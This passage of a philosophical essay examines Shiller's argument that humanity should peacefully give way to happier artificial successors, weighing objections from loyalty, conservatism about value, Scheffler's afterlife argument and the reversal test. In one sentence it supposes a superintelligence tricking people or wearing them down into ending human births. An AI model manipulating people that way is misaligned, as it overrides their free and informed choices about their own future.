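He concludes that once we can make such beings, we should bring about our own extinction. He rules out force and suicide, and he would not stop anyone from having natural children. He claims only that replacing ourselves would be the good and decent thing to do, and he leaves open whether refusing would be wrong.

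Shiller assumes that artificial minds could be conscious, and he thinks it very reasonable to doubt that we could ever recognise one. But someone who rejects his argument only because of this doubt would have to accept it if the doubt went away.

Shiller may be too optimistic in expecting designers to leave out of our successors the unpleasant traits that evolution favored because they helped our ancestors survive. Developers train today's AI systems on human writing, which is full of human vices. And if the successors had to compete for resources, selection could remove their capacity for joy, as in Bostrom's world of mindless outsourcers.

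Shiller supports his moral principle by comparing it with a widely accepted one, that we shouldn't take a small gain that causes future generations a far larger loss. Burning too much fuel is an example. This is Parfit's non-identity problem again, because energy policy affects who meets whom and when they have children. Burning less would have led to different people being born, instead of making the same people better off. So burning too much must be wrong because it means choosing a future with less well-being over one with more. Choosing the future with more well-being should then be right for the same reason. Shiller adds that if only harms counted, we could hardly ever adopt a policy with distant effects, because nearly all such policies do some harm.

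This is a good argument for caring how well future beings live, whoever they are, but it doesn't show that we should care about nothing else. A couple can agree that it would be wrong to have a miserable child for the sake of a small convenience and still choose to have a child of their own when the same money would help strangers have a happier one. The principle would also require the successors to make way for any beings they could build with significantly better lives than their own, and so on until no significant improvement was possible.

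Shiller considers three objections. The first is that struggle and imperfection make human lives better. He replies that designers could give artificial beings struggles too, and that humans are very unlikely to have exactly the right amount of misery already. The second is that we could improve humans instead. He thinks that making new beings would be easier than repairing bodies that nobody designed for repair, and that improved humans would still need food and space. The third is that humans add to the world's diversity. He replies that artificial beings could differ from one another far more than humans do.

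He grants that a reader who finds the conclusion absurd may instead reject one of the argument's assumptions. Such a reader could deny that we can create or recognise artificial minds, deny that we owe much to future generations, or hold that humans have some value that successors could not replace. Most people who think the peaceful ending would be a loss hold some version of this last view.

Toby Ord has expressed a feeling close to Shiller's. The American Scholar's *The End Is Only the Beginning* quotes him as saying that he loves humanity "not because we are Homo sapiens, but because of our capacity to flourish". Beings who flourished more than we do would have more of what he loves, but this does not commit him to replacing us, since someone can love a friend for her kindness without being willing to exchange her for a kinder stranger.

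### Torres's three kinds of view

Torres sorts views about extinction by what their holders think is bad about it. Almost everyone agrees that it would be bad for people to suffer, or to die early against their will. On equivalence views, nothing else about extinction is bad, so it is exactly as bad as the way it comes about. On further-loss views, the absence of humans afterwards is an additional loss. Pro-extinctionists think this absence would be an improvement, though most of them oppose killing anyone.

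Equivalence views give no reason to keep humans for ever, or even to delay their end. Someone who holds one would not object to the peaceful ending, provided it really was peaceful. Torres, who mostly favours this kind of view, points out that the last generations might suffer in a way that earlier ones did not, because they could not console one another that it wasn't the end of the world. Shiller answers that they would have their artificial progeny for company. An equivalence theorist could accept the ending if a superintelligence had persuaded people with good arguments to stop having children, but not if it had tricked them or worn them down.

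Further-loss views differ on the peaceful case because they differ on what the loss is. In the nineteenth century, the utilitarian Henry Sidgwick wrote that a universal refusal to have children would be the greatest crime imaginable, since it would prevent all later human happiness. If happier successors took our place, the same reasoning might make the refusal a duty. Someone who would regret the end of science, or of the only moral agents we know of, should also be satisfied if the successors are scientists and moral agents. The philosopher Günther Anders feared that the dead would die a second time once nobody was left to remember them, but machines might remember them better than we do.

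The remaining objection is that particular human things would be lost. The narrator of Mary Shelley's novel *The Last Man* (1826) lists what disappears with humanity, including poetry, music and laughter. Successors could preserve every song and write better ones, but no human would ever sing again. This counts against the peaceful ending only if it matters in itself that humans do such things.

Not all pro-extinctionists would welcome the peaceful ending either. David Benatar holds that coming into existence is always a harm, because a life contains pain, while someone who never exists cannot miss its pleasures. He would welcome an end to human births, but if the successors could suffer at all, he would have the same reason to oppose creating them. People who want humanity gone for the sake of other species would need to know what the successors planned to do with the Earth. Shiller suggests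 they could use some of its resources and return the rest to nature. Yet he says in a footnote that a stronger thesis is about equally plausible, namely that we should also replace all animal life on Earth, because wild animals suffer so much.

### Loyalty to one's own kind

In his essay "The Human Prejudice", the philosopher Bernard Williams rejects the comparison of favouring humans to racism. Racists usually justify their preference with false claims, such as claims about intelligence. People who care especially about humans need not claim that humans are more important to the universe. Williams thinks nothing is important to the universe, because it has no point of view. Humans are important to humans, and he thinks this is a respectable reason for acting. He imagines wise, well-meaning aliens who conclude that the world would be better without us. If a human agreed to help them, he thinks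 it would be fair to ask which side that person was on.

Some critics of succession, including the AI researcher Nina Panickssery, also defend this kind of partiality. Shiller replies that attachment to one's own group, whether a sex, a race or a species, is a well-known source of bias. But not every attachment is a bias, since parents who save their own child from a fire before a stranger's are not misjudging which child is worth more.

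A more serious difficulty is that loyalty is a reason only for those who have it. If people are entitled to want human descendants simply because they are human, an engineer or a machine is equally entitled to want artificial ones. A nonhuman guardian would have no loyalty to humanity unless its makers had given it some.

The peaceful ending also differs from Williams's story because nobody in it is trying to get rid of people who want to stay. Loyalty might even favour the successors, since a woman whose grandchildren had become post-human would probably side with them against human strangers. Williams's argument therefore supports each generation's right to continue the human line if it wants to, and could support keeping humans for ever if every generation wanted to. But it would give a generation that had lost interest little reason to carry on.

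### Keeping what already exists

G. A. Cohen, a left-wing political philosopher, defended a kind of conservatism that does not depend on anyone's loyalty. In *Rescuing conservatism*, Cohen (2011) describes a bias in favour of keeping what is valuable, even when something more valuable could replace it. It would be odd to say that you will cherish your old house until a better one comes along, though you might say that you will value it until then. Cohen thinks that people can rightly value a thing as the particular thing it is, or because of its relation to them, and that we should accept some things as given. The bias is not absolute (*Finding Oneself in the Other*, Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews), so a large enough gain could outweigh it.

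*Status Quo Bias, Rationality, and Conservatism about Value* (Nebel 2015) gives the example of Job, who loses his children and later receives ten more, along with twice as many animals as before. Job still has reason to wish he had kept his first family, though he would have nothing to regret if only the total mattered.

Shiller's proposal would let everyone alive finish their life and would not take away anyone's children, but it would end things that many generations create together, such as the species and the languages, religions and customs that people pass on. Keeping such things going takes continual work. The shrine at Ise exists only because builders keep replacing its timbers, and if they stopped, a finer building next door would not fully compensate for the loss. If humanity is worth cherishing in the same way, people have some reason to keep having human children even when artificial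 ones would be better off.

This reason will be as good in the year 12,000 as it is now, so it comes closer than any of the others to a case for keeping humans for ever. But it only favours keeping humanity in existence, and a few million people might be enough for that. It also depends on what exists at the time. Nebel accepts that Cohen's principle can make it reasonable to prefer one thing while it exists, and to prefer its replacement once the replacement exists instead. After the peaceful ending, the principle would count against removing the successors to bring humans back. If earlier human species had applied it to themselves, they would also have had some reason to prevent ours from arising.

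### Projects that need later generations

In *Death and the Afterlife*, Samuel Scheffler argues that our confidence that our own lives are worthwhile depends on other people living after us. He asks readers to suppose that they will live a normal lifespan, but that the Earth will be destroyed thirty days after they die. In a second case, taken from P. D. James's novel *The Children of Men*, everyone becomes infertile. Nobody dies early in this case, but Scheffler still expects that people would lose heart. Cancer researchers, reformers and scholars might see little point in their work, and even ordinary pleasures might seem emptier.

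Knowing that humanity will end some day does not have this effect. Scheffler mentions the boy in the film *Annie Hall* who stops doing his homework because the universe is expanding. We laugh because the end is billions of years away. So if people learned that humanity would end peacefully in a thousand years, they would probably carry on much as before. But the people alive near the end would feel the loss whenever it came, so delaying the end would only change who bears the loss.

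Good successors might remove much of the loss. John Danaher, in *Why we should create artificial offspring*, argues that artificial beings could provide the "collective afterlife" that Scheffler thinks we need, meaning human-like lives that go on after ours. This would work better for some projects than others. A mathematician could be happy for machines to build on her theorem, but a doctor who hoped to end childhood leukaemia would be working on a disease that no future child would have. Scheffler's argument is therefore a strong reason not to end humanity suddenly, or before people have successors they care about, but a much weaker reason to keep humans for ever.

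### The reversal test

Critics suspect that people who want to keep the human form are attached to whatever they have now. In a survey of Californian electricity customers, one group had reliable, expensive power and another had cheaper, less reliable power. Most people in each group wanted to keep the service they had, and only 5.7 per cent of the first group and 5.8 per cent of the second chose the other service. In *The Reversal Test*, Bostrom and Ord (2006) cite this as evidence of status quo bias, an irrational preference for the way things already are, and propose a way to detect it.

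"The Reversal Test" (Bostrom and Ord, 2006) suggests that when someone thinks it would be bad to increase something, we ask whether it would be good to reduce it. For example, many people fear that raising human intelligence would have bad results overall, but hardly anyone wants to lower it. People who oppose both must believe that any small change from the current level would be for the worse. That is possible, but few levels of intelligence are likely to be like this, so anyone who thinks ours is one of them owes an explanation.

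One explanation is that change is itself disruptive. The metric system is better than American measures, but switching might not be worth the trouble. Bostrom and Ord answer with a thought experiment. A poison in the water supply will cause mild brain damage, which doctors can offset with a treatment that permanently raises intelligence. Nearly everyone would accept the treatment. Years later the poison starts to disappear, so people will become more intelligent than they have ever been. Nobody would add more poison to prevent this. But if the higher intelligence is good enough to keep, it was probably worth gaining in the first place, despite the disruption.

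The test is quite effective against someone who insists that people must live for about 80 years, with minds like ours, and never longer or better. It is less effective against someone who only wants there to be humans. Everyone alive today is human, so the human share of the population cannot rise, and there is no opposite change to ask about. It also isn't surprising for the best value to lie at one end of a range. Bostrom and Ord say that the test is less conclusive for very large changes, and replacing a species is about as large as a change can be. Clarke (2016) argues in *The reversal test, status quo bias, and opposition to human cognitive enhancement* that the test is useful in fewer situations than they believe.

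Cohen's conservatism offers another way to pass the test, because both an increase and a decrease might damage something that people rightly cherish. *Against Conservatism About Value* objects that this merely turns status quo bias into a theory. Nebel replies that favouring what exists is sometimes rational, but he calls this only a partial rescue, since the reasons for change may still be stronger. People who favour succession could also be biased. *The Memetics of AI Successionism* suggests that they may find the belief comforting.

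The risk that the successors will turn out badly is a better reason to hesitate. Bostrom and Ord point out that uncertainty alone doesn't favour leaving things as they are, because the results could also be better than anyone expects. But waiting can have great value when a change is irreversible. Suppose a year of human civilisation is worth 1, a year with good successors is worth 2, and a year with machines that feel nothing is worth 0. If there is a 10 per cent chance that the successors feel nothing, then over a million years the choices compare like this:

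- Never replacing humans is worth 1 million.
- Replacing them now is worth 0.9 × 2 million, or 1.8 million on average.
- Waiting a century to find out whether the successors are conscious, and then choosing, is worth about 1.9 million.

With these numbers, replacing humans immediately is better than never replacing them, but waiting is better still. Risk and the downsides of change are therefore mainly reasons to go slowly. They would favour keeping humans forever only if nobody could ever find out whether the successors were conscious and the chance that they were not was more than 50%.

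### Whether staying the same would be a catastrophe

If better lives are possible, keeping everyone as they are for ever might be one of the worst things that people could do. Ord thinks that reaching our full potential would probably mean becoming something beyond today's humanity. He and Bostrom imagine a tribe of *Australopithecus*, an ape-like relative of our ancestors, debating whether to raise their intelligence to the level of modern humans. The tribe could not have foreseen literature, poetry or most of what we now value. If they had voted to stay as they were and enforced the decision, all of this would have been lost without anyone knowing.

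A powerful argument against stasis is that banning every improvement would deny longer and richer lives to billions of people who wanted them, and the ruling power would probably need an oppressive police force to enforce the ban. Some people would gain because they wouldn't have to compete with enhanced neighbours, but that benefit is small compared with the harm of a million years of preventable illness and early death.

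But the tribe's story does not support replacing humans. Poetry became possible because humans appeared, and it would have been possible even if some *Australopithecus* had survived. If a few thousand of them were still living in an African valley, Shakespeare's work would be no less valuable, and most people would be horrified by a plan to let them die out. Stasis would be a catastrophe because it would stop new kinds of beings from arising, and keeping some of the old kind does not do that.

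### A world with both

Suppose some people stay human and have human children, others become post-human, and artificial beings fill the rest of the solar system. Everyone is free to change or stay the same, and many supporters of enhancement already believe in this kind of freedom. In a 2001 essay described in The American Scholar, Anders Sandberg argued that people have a right to modify themselves as they wish, for the same reason that nobody should force disabled people to have corrective surgery.

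This world would satisfy most of the arguments for keeping humans. Loyal humans could continue their own kind, and what Cohen would cherish would still exist. People with long projects would have both human and artificial successors. The complaint about stasis would lose nearly all its force, since anyone who wanted a better kind of life could have it.

Someone who wanted the greatest possible total of well-being would still object, because the sunlight humans kept could instead support a great many happy artificial lives. If humans kept the Earth's sunlight, artificial beings would have to do without only 4.5 parts in ten billion of the Sun's output. But if solar panels could turn a fifth of that sunlight into electricity, and each artificial mind ran on 100 watts, the sunlight could support about 350 trillion minds, more than 40,000 for every human now alive.

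Shiller's position is milder than this, because his proposal would shrink the human population drastically but doesn't strictly require the human line to end. He says keeping a token number of humans in small communities, for the sake of diversity, would be consistent with the spirit of his proposal. If those communities went on having children, humanity would continue.

He also says, a little awkwardly, that it may be unfair to create beings who are worse off in order to make the world more diverse. This could be a reason not to have human children in the mixed world, when artificial ones would have better lives. But most parents would have human children because they wanted them, and not to add to the world's variety. The children could have good lives by any ordinary standard, and if they were free to change as adults, they would not be stuck with the disadvantages. The objection is much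 stronger if the best changes work only in early childhood. (Benatar, of course, would object to every birth, human or artificial.)

Inequality is another objection, since the humans would be far less capable than their neighbours. Bostrom and Ord discuss a milder version, in which only some people enhance themselves, perhaps because others refuse on religious grounds. They ask whether things would be better if the people who wanted enhancement suffered slight brain damage instead. Hardly anyone would say yes, so the gap alone is a weak reason to forbid enhancement. The gap would matter far more if the stronger side used it to mistreat the humans.

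The mixed world also limits the harm of wrongly believing that the successors can feel. If they felt nothing and humans had died out, there would be nobody left for whom the future could be good or bad. A human population would guard against this and need only a tiny share of the Sun's light, so it would be worth keeping for as long as any doubt remained.
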